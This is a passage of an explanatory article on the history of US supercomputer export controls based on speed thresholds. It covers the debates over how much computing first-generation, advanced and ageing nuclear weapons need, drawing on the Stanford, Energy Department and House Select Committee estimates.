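# Estimating the computing needs of nuclear weapons and other military applications to set export controls

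## How computer exports came to be controlled by speed

Export controls on computers require sellers to get government permission before shipping certain machines abroad. From the 1980s the United States based these controls on speed. Computers that could perform more than a set number of operations per second fell under special restrictions, while slower ones faced lighter rules or none. The stated purpose was to hold back military work in unfriendly countries, since fast computers help people design nuclear weapons, break codes and build advanced arms. To set such a limit sensibly, officials need to know how much computing each of those activities takes. Officials and researchers have tried several times to find out, and since 2022 the same problem has returned with US rules on AI chips and AI models.

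### Licences and dual-use goods

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. According to the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of Congress, US law lets the President require a licence for items that may raise a national security or foreign policy concern, and drop the requirement when concerns change. The Department of Commerce decides on most computer exports and can approve a sale, with or without conditions, or refuse it.

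Computers are hard to license because they are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. A machine that calculates the airflow around a car can do the same for a missile. During the Cold War, Western governments dealt with such goods jointly through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to stop Western technology from adding to the Soviet bloc's military strength. Its members came to include Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland, according to Fitzwater (1991), then the White House press secretary. They kept common lists of goods that needed a licence for export to the Eastern bloc.

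Until the mid-1980s those restrictions covered nearly every computer bound for a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study funded by the Commerce Department, describes how their strictness varied with politics. The Ford administration let Control Data Corporation sell large computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, but the Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled several sales of high-end computers in response to Soviet human rights policy and the invasion of Afghanistan.

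By the mid-1980s, factories around the world were making millions of personal computers, and blanket control became impossible because no government could track them all to their users. In January 1985 Commerce lifted controls on the first of these machines, including the IBM PC-XT. Controls remained on the fast, expensive machines that people then called supercomputers and that policy papers of the 1990s mostly called high-performance computers (HPCs). An HPC is a computer much faster than the ordinary machines of its day. That definition shifts every year, so a licensing officer needs a control threshold, a specific speed above which the rule applies.

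### From a list of machines to a number

Once Japanese firms could build supercomputers, American controls alone would only have shifted sales to Japan, so in 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to regulate exports jointly. At first they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest models. New models came under the rules when they passed 100 megaflops, or 100 million floating-point operations per second (a floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic on the kind of numbers that scientists use). The governments did not publish the terms. American manufacturers thought the decisions arbitrary. *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) reports that they also complained that Japan enforced the guidelines more loosely on its own firms.

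Congress responded in 1988 with a trade act that required Commerce to define a supercomputer. That December the department proposed a threshold of 160 megaflops, the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer from the mid-1970s. This first published threshold was based on the speed of an existing machine rather than the amount of arithmetic needed for work on warheads or ciphers. In January 1990 Commerce proposed three thresholds, 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, matched to stricter or looser safeguards for different countries. It had still not issued a final rule when the United States and Japan reopened their agreement.

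In June 1990 CoCom changed its unit for rating computers to millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. One MTOPS is roughly one megaflop. The formula takes the rate at which the hardware can carry out various types of operations and adjusts for the length of the numbers it handles. It gives a peak speed, not the speed at which the computer will do any given task.

A computer's real speed can differ widely from the speed the formula gives. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that the real speed varies with the work, because some operations take longer than others and some can overlap. Many programs that simulate the flow of air or water depend more on memory size than on processor speed. Regulators accepted these faults because the formula was simple, ignored software and could rank very different designs on one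 scale. The multilateral control regime did not adopt another measure until the mid-2000s.

In June 1991 the United States and Japan set the supercomputer threshold at 195 MTOPS. Above it, export conditions depended on the destination. The two supplier countries traded freely with each other, close allies such as Britain and France faced minimal conditions, South Korea and Sweden had to accept a safeguards plan, and exports to a country such as Iran were generally refused. Safeguards plans could be burdensome. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), a joint American and Russian paper, describes one that kept citizens of restricted countries away from the hardware, controlled how passwords were issued, fixed in advance which programs could run and prohibited network connections.

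Within two years the limit was out of date, and the rules classed makers of desktop workstations, the powerful machines that engineers and film studios used, as supercomputer companies. When Bill Clinton visited one of them, Silicon Graphics, in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because her company was already building workstations above it. That September a government committee on promoting exports proposed 2,000 MTOPS. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart show that this was only the American aim in talks with Japan, though Johnston gives it as the new definition. The talks ended at 1,500 MTOPS, which Commerce wrote into its regulations in February 1994. That limit stood until January 1996, when the government introduced separate thresholds for different groups of countries.

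The control threshold rose nearly eightfold between 1991 and 1994 because the market had moved to faster computers, not because anyone had discovered that nuclear weapons needed more computing. The increase came after a delay and some bargaining. Goodman and colleagues thought the earlier debates had lacked both good data and a clear method.

### The official purposes

Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, announced the 195 MTOPS definition and said the George H. W. Bush administration was particularly concerned about the development of nuclear weapons and missiles. He singled out countries that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. CoCom's target had been the Soviet bloc, but as the bloc broke up, attention was turning to states such as Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. Senator John Glenn, a leading advocate of tight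 controls, had warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without conducting a test.

Bush's *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency* (March 1992) gave a longer list: cryptology (the making and breaking of codes), strategic defence and "submarine warfare". Goodman and colleagues call the last item anti-submarine warfare, the detection and tracking of an enemy's submarines, which had been one of the standard Cold War arguments for the controls. Neither Bush nor Fitzwater said what speed any of these activities needed, or gave a calculation linking them to the 195 MTOPS figure.

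The controls also had a use that needed no such calculation. Nine days after the supercomputer announcement, Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Constraints on Trade With China*, reported that the United States was limiting sales of high-performance computers to China because Chinese organisations had transferred missile technology to other countries. The administration began lifting the limits in February 1992, after China promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports. When access to computers is used to influence a country's behaviour in this way, it hardly matters what the machines can compute. A permanent threshold at a particular speed needs more justification.

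### Three premises

Goodman and colleagues tried to state that argument in full. The government wanted an assessment before another round of talks with Japan in 1995, and the authors had about three months for it. They concluded that any control of this kind rests on three premises:

- There are problems of great importance to national security that people cannot solve, or can solve only in a badly degraded form, without high-performance computers.
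- There are countries of concern with the scientific and military means to pursue those problems.
- High-performance computers have features that make it possible to control them.

There is reason to restrict computer sales only if important problems need fast computers and adversaries can use the answers. A country that can calculate the shape of an advanced fighter but cannot manufacture the aircraft has gained little from its supercomputer. Even when there is good reason to restrict sales, doing so has no effect if the computers cannot be controlled.

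How well computer exports can be controlled depends largely on the number and size of the machines. In the early 1990s Cray Research had just over 300 of its main supercomputers installed, and each took considerable effort to set up, so the company and the government could know where each one was. According to Goodman, Levin and colleagues, workstation makers were selling about half a million machines a year. Users had begun to link these into clusters that could do some of the work of supercomputers.

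The 1995 study found a strong case that all three premises had held during the Cold War, but a weaker case that they still held when it was written. It also noted that the premise about important problems assumes that processing speed matters most for solving them and that a single figure such as MTOPS can measure that speed. If this assumption is wrong for some military task, a speed threshold set at any level will miss that task.

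### The least computer that will do

The computer used for a project may be faster than the work requires. Goodman and colleagues therefore distinguished the machine actually used from the minimum requirement, the least powerful computer on which the work can be done usefully. The designers of the American F-22 fighter used a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. An IBM mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS could probably have done the job, but the Cray was more economical because long runs on a slower computer leave expensive engineers and facilities idle.

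An official who thought this kind of design work needed 958 MTOPS would have believed that the 1991 threshold of 195 MTOPS kept it out of reach. If the work needed only 189 MTOPS, that threshold was already slightly too high to do so. Under the 1994 threshold of 1,500 MTOPS, both computers fell outside the supercomputer rules.

Minimum requirements are hard to establish, though. The researchers asked practitioners for the least computing power needed to run their programs, but engineers do not normally think in those terms. Most regard their present computer as barely adequate, and the researchers admit that the answers could be rather subjective. Whether a program runs "usefully" often depends on a deadline as well. A system that tracks a missile has to finish within minutes, seconds or less, whereas an aircraft designer can wait overnight. An adversary willing to wait longer for results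 than an American programme manager may therefore need less computing power.

The minimum computing requirement for a fixed problem tends to fall over time, because better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. However, people also choose to work on larger problems over time.

### Why simulation absorbs computing power

The equations that describe an explosion, an airflow or a storm are usually too complicated to solve with pen and paper, as an article on the demand for supercomputers explained in Los Alamos Science (1983), the magazine of the American weapons laboratory. A computer can handle them by dividing space into a grid of small cells and time into short steps. At each step, it calculates the pressure, temperature and other quantities in every cell from the values at the previous step. Smaller cells give more detailed results.

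Smaller cells also require shorter time steps. In many common methods the calculation becomes unstable if a disturbance can cross much more than one cell in a single step, so halving the width of the cells means halving the time step. A two-dimensional grid of 100 by 100 cells that runs for 1,000 steps needs 10 million cell updates. Halving the cell width gives 200 by 200 cells and 2,000 steps, or 80 million updates, which is eight times the work. In three dimensions the same change raises the count from 1 billion to 16 billion. Xue, Droegemeier and Weber (2007) give this factor of 16 for weather models, along with an eightfold increase in memory. In general, making the grid *r* times finer in *d* dimensions multiplies the work by *r*^(*d*+1) and the memory by *r*^*d*.

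The thresholds of 195 and 1,500 MTOPS differ by a factor of about 7.7. If the running time is to stay the same, that increase in speed is not quite enough to halve the grid spacing in two dimensions, and in three dimensions it allows cells about 40 per cent narrower. A laboratory that receives a computer several times faster can therefore use up the whole gain on a modest improvement in detail. Goodman and colleagues observed that programs soon outgrew each new machine, until it seemed slower than the one it had replaced.

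Adding a third dimension of 100 cells to a flat grid multiplies the computing work by 100, even if the cells stay the same size. Real weapons are three-dimensional, but early nuclear weapons programs assumed that the device was symmetrical so that they could simulate it in one or two dimensions, because the computers of the time lacked the speed and memory for three, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023). For a three-dimensional simulation of detonating high explosive, the National Academies estimate that a tenfold finer grid needs a thousand times the storage and takes at least ten times as long to run, even on a machine enlarged to match.

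People often ask the American weapons laboratories how much computing is enough. The National Academies say it depends on the purpose of the simulation. Simulations still cannot resolve every physical scale that matters inside a nuclear weapon, but calculations that test modelling assumptions against experiments are routine. Anyone estimating how much computing nuclear weapons require must first specify which weapon they mean and what its designers already know from tests.

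## Whether a first nuclear weapon requires a supercomputer

A country does not need a supercomputer to design its first atomic bomb. American scientists designed both of the bomb types dropped on Japan in 1945 with mechanical calculators, because electronic computers did not yet exist. Supporters of tight export controls accepted this but argued that a supercomputer would let a country without nuclear weapons build a better one in less time and with fewer tests. In 1990, when IBM and Cray wanted to sell supercomputers to customers in Brazil, Israel and India, officials had to decide whether that was reason enough to block the sales.

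### The case for withholding the machines

Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, attacked the sales in The Washington Post in April 1990. A longer version, *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990), followed in the Wisconsin Academy Review that winter. In both articles he conceded that a country could make its first atomic bomb without a supercomputer. But he argued that a supercomputer would let the country design more efficient warheads with very few tests, as well as the long-range missiles to carry them. He thought these advantages were crucial for countries with limited money and manpower.

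Milhollin took his figures from the Department of Energy, which oversees the American weapons laboratories. The department estimated that designers had needed about 180 physical tests to develop the high-explosive part of a 1955-vintage nuclear weapon. By the time Milhollin wrote, computation had cut that number to fewer than five. The department also estimated that a team of scientists with 1940s calculators would take five years to do what a Cray did in one second.

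In the longer article, Milhollin added that the department had used a Cray to recalculate the Manhattan Project's bomb design. The Cray calculated the correct yield (the energy the bomb releases) in twenty minutes, while nobody in the 1940s could determine it without a test. Milhollin gives no title or date for the department's estimates, so readers cannot check their assumptions.

He used them to answer a common objection from supporters of the sales, that the first bombs were built without supercomputers. He replied that tests made up for the missing computing power in the early days. On this view, a country can substitute computing for testing, and without the computer it has to run more tests. Senator Glenn's warning about arsenals built without tests depends on the same reasoning.

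### The case against

In June 1990, between Milhollin's two articles, the computing consultant Jack Worlton published *Some Myths About High Performance Computers*, a technical report on computers and weapon design. Goodman and colleagues cited it in their 1995 study for Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control (CISAC), when they wrote that the "common knowledge" that designing nuclear weapons takes enormous computing power "is not and never was true".

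Goodman and colleagues judged that people with the right expertise could repeat the wartime work today without any computer. An ordinary personal computer would make the calculations much easier, and by 1995 it was already much more powerful than anything the first American designers had. The Energy Department supplied evidence to both sides of the debate. Its April 1995 paper, which Goodman and colleagues relied on for more demanding work, found that workstations of about 1,400 MTOPS could run "fairly robust" weapon simulations if they did nothing else. The export threshold was then 1,500 MTOPS, so such a workstation fell just outside the supercomputer rules.

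The study's formal judgement is that computers below 1,500 MTOPS, the threshold then in force, are enough to design first-generation weapons. That figure is not a minimum requirement, since the wartime weapons were designed without electronic computers. Later generations of weapons require both faster machines and data from nuclear tests.

History since 1945 supports the same conclusion. Milhollin dated the invention of the supercomputer to the mid-1970s. By then the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had exploded hydrogen bombs, and India had carried out its first nuclear test, in 1974.

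### What the savings figures measure

Milhollin had conceded that a first bomb was possible without a supercomputer, so he and the Stanford authors did not contradict each other on that point. How much a supercomputer would save remained in dispute, and the Energy Department's figures are less helpful on that question than they look.

The fall from 180 tests to fewer than five counts only tests of the conventional high explosive, so it is not evidence that a computer can replace a nuclear explosion. Since 1955, American designers had also gained decades of experience and a large stock of measurements from nuclear explosions. Their computer models were partly built on these measurements, and they used new results to check and refine them. Goodman and colleagues considered the availability of such data more crucial than that of fast computers. A country that bought a Cray in 1990 would not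 have received the test data with it, and there is no reason to think it could have managed with five tests.

The twenty-minute calculation has a similar weakness. The Cray reproduced an answer the department already knew, using models that American laboratories had been correcting for decades. A newcomer would be using its own models to predict the yield of a device that nobody had exploded.

The estimate of five years of hand calculation is plausible but is of little use in setting export controls. The Cray-1 had a peak speed of 160 million operations per second, and five years is about 158 million seconds, so a team would have to complete roughly one operation per second, day and night, to match one second of the Cray's work. The relevant comparison is between the Cray and the best computer the buyer could get anyway, because no buyer in 1990 faced a choice between a Cray and a room full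 of 1940s calculators.

Milhollin (1997) told a House subcommittee in *Selling US Supercomputers* that in 1992 computers of up to 12.5 million operations per second could be exported without a licence, even to Russia or China. By a rough calculation, if the Energy Department's Cray was as fast as a Cray-1, such a computer would be about 13 times slower, and the twenty-minute job would take a little over four hours. If the department's machine was closer in speed to the 958 MTOPS Cray used by the F-22 designers, the job would take about a day.

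Peak speeds are a poor guide to real running times, and a small machine might not have enough memory. Designers also need many runs. At twenty minutes each, a thousand runs would occupy the Cray for two weeks, while the slower machine would need about six months. But the runs can be split among machines, so a laboratory with a dozen small computers could make up most of the difference. For calculations of this size, losing access to a supercomputer delays a programme by weeks or months.

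One of Milhollin's figures did use a sensible baseline. The Technion, an Israeli technical university that wanted a Cray, stated in a brochure that the machine would do in one month calculations that then took eight years, which made it 96 times faster than the university's existing computers. But a brochure meant to promote a purchase is weak evidence, and the Technion could presumably have bought faster computers that fell below the supercomputer threshold.

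The disagreement over baselines came up again in 1997, this time about a laboratory that already had weapons. Silicon Graphics had shipped four computers without export licences to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories. Russia's atomic energy minister boasted of a tenfold gain in computing power, and the Energy Department gave Congress a lower estimate. Milhollin objected that the department's baseline assumed the Russians would take nearly every Pentium personal computer off their designers' desks and link them using the most advanced software available. He wanted the new computers compared with the machines the laboratory had actually been using, and reported that some of the department's own experts put the gain at thirty to a hundred times.

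The laboratory's existing machines are the baseline for measuring how much the sale helped it at the time. But an export control has to be judged on how much a ban could have hurt the laboratory, and the baseline for that is what it could have built from uncontrolled parts. Milhollin was right that linking office computers takes effort and skill, so the harm from a ban lies somewhere between the two figures. The choice of baseline hardly matters for a first weapon, because a single personal computer is enough.

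In that testimony Milhollin also called the Stanford study "seriously flawed" and said its findings did not support its recommendations. But his examples were Russian and Chinese institutes that could use American machines to improve existing arsenals. He did not argue that a country needed a supercomputer to build its first bomb.

### The proposed sales to Brazil

IBM had two Brazilian customers in 1990. One was the aircraft maker Embraer, which Milhollin described as an arm of the Brazilian Air Force. The deal was for two vector processors, worth only $400,000 in total. These add-on units, which apply the same arithmetic to long rows of numbers, would have raised Embraer's existing IBM mainframe to supercomputer speed. The other customer, the University of São Paulo, wanted a 110-megaflop machine.

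Milhollin's objections to Embraer mostly concerned missiles. The company was trying, through a firm called Orbita, to turn a Brazilian space launcher into a nuclear-capable missile, and in January 1988 Libyan buyers had offered to pay the development costs. Embraer also belonged to a Brazilian team that was helping Iraq build long-range missiles, according to the Wisconsin Academy Review article. Its connection with nuclear weapons was less direct, through staff exchanges with the air force's research arm, which West German intelligence believed was secretly making nuclear weapon material.

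The evidence about the University of São Paulo more clearly involved nuclear work. A group on the campus had built small centrifuges for enriching uranium and a laboratory-scale plant for extracting plutonium. It was also planning a secret reactor that could make enough plutonium for one bomb a year.

On Milhollin's own evidence, Brazil still lacked the material for a bomb, which no computer could supply. While the reactor was still a plan, Brazilian scientists had time to do their calculations on slower machines, and finishing the design some months earlier would not have made the first bomb ready any sooner. Brazil never tested a nuclear weapon and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1998, so its later history cannot show how much the IBM machines would have helped.

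The argument about missiles is harder to dismiss. Embraer had a legitimate reason to calculate airflow around aircraft, but Milhollin pointed out that the calculations for missiles are basically the same, and a working missile project could have used Embraer's results. That is a reason to refuse the sale, but it is irrelevant to whether a first bomb needs a supercomputer.

Supporters of the sales offered security plans under which inspectors would check who had used the computers and for what. Milhollin thought such plans could work only for a machine with a single user and a single purpose. India already had a Cray used only to forecast the monsoon, and Brazil had an IBM supercomputer used only to process seismic data for oil exploration. An audit of either would quickly reveal an unrelated program or the wrong kind of data. The new machines would serve many users, including whole university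 faculties. Physicists at Hebrew University in Jerusalem, for example, could legitimately study nuclear fusion with the same programs that a hydrogen bomb designer needs. He added that sending inspectors to Embraer several times a year would soon cost more than the profit on a $400,000 sale.

The State and Commerce Departments backed the exports, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency resisted them with help from the Energy Department. Milhollin reported in The Washington Post that the Pentagon now favoured the sales, although it had vetoed all of them under Reagan. By the winter, he listed the Pentagon among the opponents.

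The opponents could argue for refusal based on the buyers' conduct, without proving that the computers were essential or estimating what a bomb designer has to compute. Commerce's own regulations set five criteria for buyers, including membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspection of all nuclear activities. According to Milhollin, Brazil, Israel and India met none of them.

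A refusal based on speed would not have lasted long. In the spring of 1990 the Commerce Department wanted to raise the threshold for a supercomputer from 100 megaflops to 150, which would have let São Paulo have its 110-megaflop machine without a security plan. Japan preferred to stay at 100. In June 1991, about fourteen months after Milhollin's first article, the United States and Japan settled on 195 MTOPS, which put São Paulo's machine below the threshold.

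### What added cost and delay are worth

An export control that cannot stop a country from building a weapon may still be worth having if it makes the weapon slower or more expensive to build. Goodman and colleagues held that an export policy also succeeds when it makes acquiring a technology much more costly, slow and uncertain for adversaries. They would have kept an application under protection if other countries could run it on freely available computers only with great effort.

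A first nuclear weapon does not meet even this lower standard, because computers powerful enough for it are sold everywhere. The study concluded that trying to block first-generation programmes through computer controls would be futile, probably futile enough to damage the credibility of export controls in general. According to a later summary by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the study also predicted that controls on widely available machines would place an unreasonable burden on the computer industry.

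The strongest evidence that raising a rival's costs can work, but can also backfire, comes from the naval rivalry between Britain and France in the mid-nineteenth century, when warships were changing from sail to steam. According to *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive* (Arquilla 1996), the British concluded that controlling exports of steam engines raised French costs by more than 35 per cent. France paid the higher costs because it considered a steam engine industry of its own indispensable to a great power, and it set out to compete with Britain.

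Arquilla saw something similar in India. American policy had long been very restrictive towards India, yet by 1996 it had developed computers of about 3,000 MTOPS, while Russia and China were reaching only about 1,500. Three countries are too few to prove that American refusals drove the Indian effort, but the figures show that the refusals had not left India behind the other two. If a buyer responds to a ban by building its own machines, the ban delays it by a few years and then leaves the seller with less influence over it than before.

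The delay therefore matters most to the seller when a country has everything its weapons programme needs except the computing. Israel came closest to this among the buyers in 1990. Milhollin said it had a secret nuclear weapons programme, and he cited a 1987 Pentagon-sponsored study which found that scientists at the Soreq nuclear laboratory were developing computer programs for hydrogen bombs but could not yet carry out the necessary calculations. He also reported a case that a congressional investigation revealed in October 1988. Two Israelis whom Los Alamos had turned away used an access line in an American technician's garage to reach one of its Crays, and finished a piece of weapons work before they left the country.

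Israel, however, was trying to advance beyond its first weapons. Arquilla likewise expected that the looser American rules announced in October 1995 would do less to create new nuclear states than to help countries that already had some weapons refine them and build more without detection.

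## Computing for advanced and ageing nuclear weapons

A country that already has nuclear weapons may want to make them lighter and more powerful, or to confirm that its old ones still work. How much computing it needs depends on how sophisticated the design is, how much data the country has from nuclear tests, and how much uncertainty about the weapon's performance its government will accept. A desktop computer is enough for a laboratory to check a small change to a simple, well-tested bomb, but the fastest machine in the world may be too slow to give a government assurance about a compact hydrogen bomb that nobody has tested.

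Between 1995 and 1999, American researchers, officials and congressional investigators tried to express these needs as computing speeds. Their estimates range from 200 to more than 1 million MTOPS.

### How test data correct a model

In 1995 no computer could run weapon simulations based entirely on fundamental physics, according to Goodman and colleagues. Designers therefore fill the gaps with approximations that contain adjustable numbers, which they tune until the simulation matches measurements from real explosions. These data can substitute for computing power because even a fairly simple model tuned this way can give good answers for weapons like the ones tested.

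Designers also have to validate the model. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), part of an investigation that Representative Christopher Cox led into China's acquisition of American technology, describes how scientists simulate a past test and check whether the computed results come close to the measured ones. The more a new weapon differs from the tested one, the weaker this agreement is as evidence that the model is accurate for the new weapon. The evidence is also weaker if the designers used the same test to adjust the model, so a country with only a handful of tests has few left for checking.

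Before the test ban, American laboratories could resolve doubts about a weapon with a nuclear test. They used computers to interpret the results and help with the next design, but according to GAO, testing ultimately determined whether a weapon worked.

Without tests, designers can still find out how much the uncertainties in a simulation affect its results. They run it many times, changing one uncertain quantity at a time, and compare the results with whatever data they have. If a model has ten uncertain quantities and the designers try three values of each, changing one at a time takes 21 runs. Trying every combination takes 3^10, or 59,049, runs, which at an hour each comes to almost seven years. A faster computer shortens the wait, but designers still learn only the range of outcomes that the model allows. They cannot tell from the runs which outcome is right, or whether the model leaves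 out something important.

A government that accepts a wide range of possible outcomes can stop after a few runs on a coarse grid. Narrowing that range takes more runs, finer grids and more detailed physics, with no natural point at which to stop adding them.

### The Stanford and Energy Department estimates

Goodman and colleagues judged in their 1995 Stanford study that designing second-generation and later weapons requires nuclear tests and a computer capable of at least 1,500 MTOPS. They thought no computer then available was likely to be enough without test data.

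That figure was also the export threshold, and the study's discussion of nuclear weapons contains no calculation that leads to it. The figure cannot be a minimum requirement for a country that is free to test, because hydrogen bombs were developed before the Cray-1, which had only about a tenth of that speed.

The Stanford authors gave no figure for the computing needed to maintain existing weapons without tests. They expected confidence in an untested stockpile to decline, and thought extensive simulation on the most powerful computers available could slow this. But they added that other countries might choose simpler safety measures that need far less computing.

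The Energy Department studied the question again after the House Committee on National Security directed it and the Defense Department, in December 1997, to assess the risks of selling computers of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. Tier 3 was the group, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, for which the 1996 US rules set separate civilian and military thresholds. The Energy Department finished its study in June 1998, and GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) summarises it. The department concluded that the effect of a fast computer depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on whether the country has good test data relevant to it.

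China stood to gain the most, particularly if a ban stopped all nuclear testing. It was working on advanced designs but had carried out only 45 tests, while the United States had carried out more than a thousand.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear devices in May 1998, a few weeks before the department finished its study. The department thought that measurements from these tests might let the two countries make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Russia had less to gain because of its long testing experience, although computers could add to its confidence that its stockpile was reliable. A country just starting out would probably build only rudimentary weapons, for which personal computers were adequate.

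In this ranking, countries with a moderate amount of test data gain the most from a fast computer. A country with no data cannot check its simulations, so it learns little from extra speed. A country that has run a very large number of tests has already answered many of the questions. A nuclear test can therefore make the computers a country already owns more useful to its weapon designers, even if it imports no new ones.

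The Washington Post's *Helping Others Build the Bomb* (1998) reported the same study in stronger terms. According to the article, China, India and Pakistan would need computers that perform about four billion operations per second, or 4,000 MTOPS, to improve their bomb designs. That speed is the top of the range in GAO's summary for India and Pakistan, but GAO wrote only that the two countries might make better use of such machines. The difference matters for export controls because, if designers merely benefit from a 4,000 MTOPS computer, a ban on it leaves them working more slowly on a less powerful one.

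### The Select Committee's table

The most detailed figures came from a briefing that Thomas Cook of Los Alamos prepared for the House Committee on Commerce in September 1998, according to the notes to *High Performance Computers*. The House Select Committee used them in a table that sets computing demand, in MTOPS, against test data and the maturity of the weapon:

| Test data | Rudimentary weapons | Intermediate weapons | Advanced and ageing weapons |
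|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 200–400 (United States, Britain, France, Russia, China) | 200–400 (United States, Britain, France, Russia) | 400–10,000 (United States, Britain, France, Russia; China if it has American or Russian test codes) |
| Some | 400–1,000 (no country) | 1,000–4,000 (China, India, Pakistan) | 4,000–1,000,000 (China) |
| Little or none | 400–4,000 (North Korea) | 4,000–10,000 (Israel) | Over 1,000,000 (China, for designs it may not have tested) |

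"Full" data means a country has thoroughly explored a type of weapon, with tests of both new and aged examples. "Some" means between one and six tests for each class of warhead. The bottom row covers countries with at most a few tests to prove the concept, and designs that nobody has tested since their parts were ten years old, so a well-tested warhead can drop to this row as it ages.

Test data matter more as the design becomes more advanced. For a rudimentary weapon, having no test data instead of full data raises the computing requirement by at most a factor of twenty, from 200 to 4,000 MTOPS. For an advanced weapon, the requirement can rise from 400 MTOPS to more than a million, a factor of at least 2,500.

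The committee estimated that complete three-dimensional models would require one million MTOPS. It considered these models critical for judging a new warhead, or a major change to an old one, without a test. The estimate is 100 times the 10,000 MTOPS figure, which is about the increase expected from adding a third dimension of 100 cells to a two-dimensional grid. Two-dimensional models might be enough for smaller changes, although they always leave some error because a nuclear explosion happens in three dimensions. The committee called computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS useful for this work but added that their "precise utility" was unclear.

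Some entries seem too high to be minimum requirements. The table lists North Korea as needing 400 to 4,000 MTOPS for rudimentary weapons, but the Energy Department had just concluded that personal computers were adequate. The committee did not explain how the briefing arrived at its ranges, which look more like the speeds at which staff at an American laboratory could work comfortably.

### What the range means for a threshold

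Under the 1996 rules, military buyers in tier 3 needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS, and civilian buyers needed one for computers above 7,000 MTOPS. Of the table's nine entries, only advanced weapons without test data lies wholly above 7,000 MTOPS. That entry starts at 1,000,000 MTOPS, so a threshold of 500,000 would have restricted the computers it requires just as well.

A limit of 2,000 MTOPS would have more effect, because it is below the entire range for three entries, including Israel's intermediate weapons and China's advanced weapons with some test data. It would not affect the three entries whose ranges are entirely below it. The other three have ranges that extend both above and below the limit. For India and Pakistan, at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, the table does not show whether the limit would stop the work or only slow it.

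China appears in five of the nine entries, with needs ranging from 200 to more than a million MTOPS, and the committee admitted that it did not know where in that range China's needs fell. Officials could use the same page to argue for a strict threshold, because the committee thought even 2,000 MTOPS helpful for modest changes to tested Chinese warheads, or for a loose one, because no computer on sale to China could run the full three-dimensional models.

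The committee believed that China had stolen design information for several American warheads, including the W-88, which the United States carries on its submarine missiles. It wrote that computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might be powerful enough to help China use that information without further tests. If China also obtained American test data, it could move from the bottom of the table's last column to the top, and its computing needs would fall at least a hundredfold. The choice between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS seems minor by comparison. Keeping test data secret may have protected American interests more than any plausible limit on computers.

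The committee counted as many as 603 American HPCs that China might have received since 1996. About 77 per cent were below 4,000 MTOPS, and the two fastest were at about 10,000. The committee judged that China had been using such machines for nuclear weapons work, but conceded that there was little information on how China used them for any military purpose. The figures therefore do not show how much China's weapon designers gained from the machines.

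### Simulation in place of testing in the United States

The United States had more test data than any other country but ended up needing the most computing. It had been replacing its nuclear weapons every decade or so, but after it stopped testing in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, it had to keep old ones. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *High-Performance Computing for National Security* (2002) explains that ageing changes the materials and causes defects that break the symmetry that one- and two-dimensional simulations depend on.

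In 1995 the Energy Department started a ten-year programme, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, to replace test-based methods with simulation. Its first big machine came from Intel. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer* reports that in December 1996 Intel's engineers reached 1.06 teraflops, or about a trillion operations per second, with 7,264 Pentium Pro chips. The complete system was to have 9,072 chips and a peak speed of 1.8 teraflops.

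One teraflops is roughly a million MTOPS, the speed that the Select Committee later gave for three-dimensional models. The committee's figure may therefore reflect a milestone in computer building as much as the physics of warheads. In practice, three-dimensional simulations used faster machines. A modern weapon has two stages, a primary that supplies the first burst of energy and a secondary that the primary sets off. According to NNSA, the agency within the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories, the first three-dimensional simulation of a primary was done on a 3-teraflops machine, and the first of a whole weapon on a 12-teraflops machine called ASCI White.

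Los Alamos reported the whole-weapon simulations in May 2002. They ran for nearly 3,000 hours, or about four months. If such a run needed all of ASCI White, a computer of one million MTOPS would have taken about four years to complete it, or less if the run used only part of ASCI White. A laboratory willing to wait that long might accept this for a single simulation, but not for the many runs needed to explore an uncertainty.

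Some experts estimated that assessing the stockpile would take 100,000 times as much computing power as designing new weapons had. The programme's target for 2004 was 100 trillion operations per second. If the experts meant that speed, the original design work needed only about a billion operations per second, or 1,000 MTOPS. This fits the table's range for advanced weapons with full test data. The United States could design its warheads on such machines because it could then test them in nuclear explosions.

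The laboratories chose 2004 because they wanted the new tools ready while at least half of the designers and engineers with underground test experience were still working. According to Los Alamos, only these people could properly validate the simulations against past tests.

Demand kept growing after three-dimensional simulation became possible. According to NNSA, Cielo was the first machine to run such simulations routinely, at 1.4 petaflops, or about 1,400 times the committee's figure. Even Sequoia, at 20 petaflops, could handle only "entry-level" studies of how uncertainties affect a three-dimensional result. Since 2025 the stockpile programme has had El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with a peak speed of more than 2,700 petaflops.

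These purchases are a poor guide to what another country needs. The American government wants high assurance about its old weapons and has the money to pay for it. A government with lower standards could rebuild its warheads to a tested design every ten or fifteen years and would then have much less ageing to simulate.

### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

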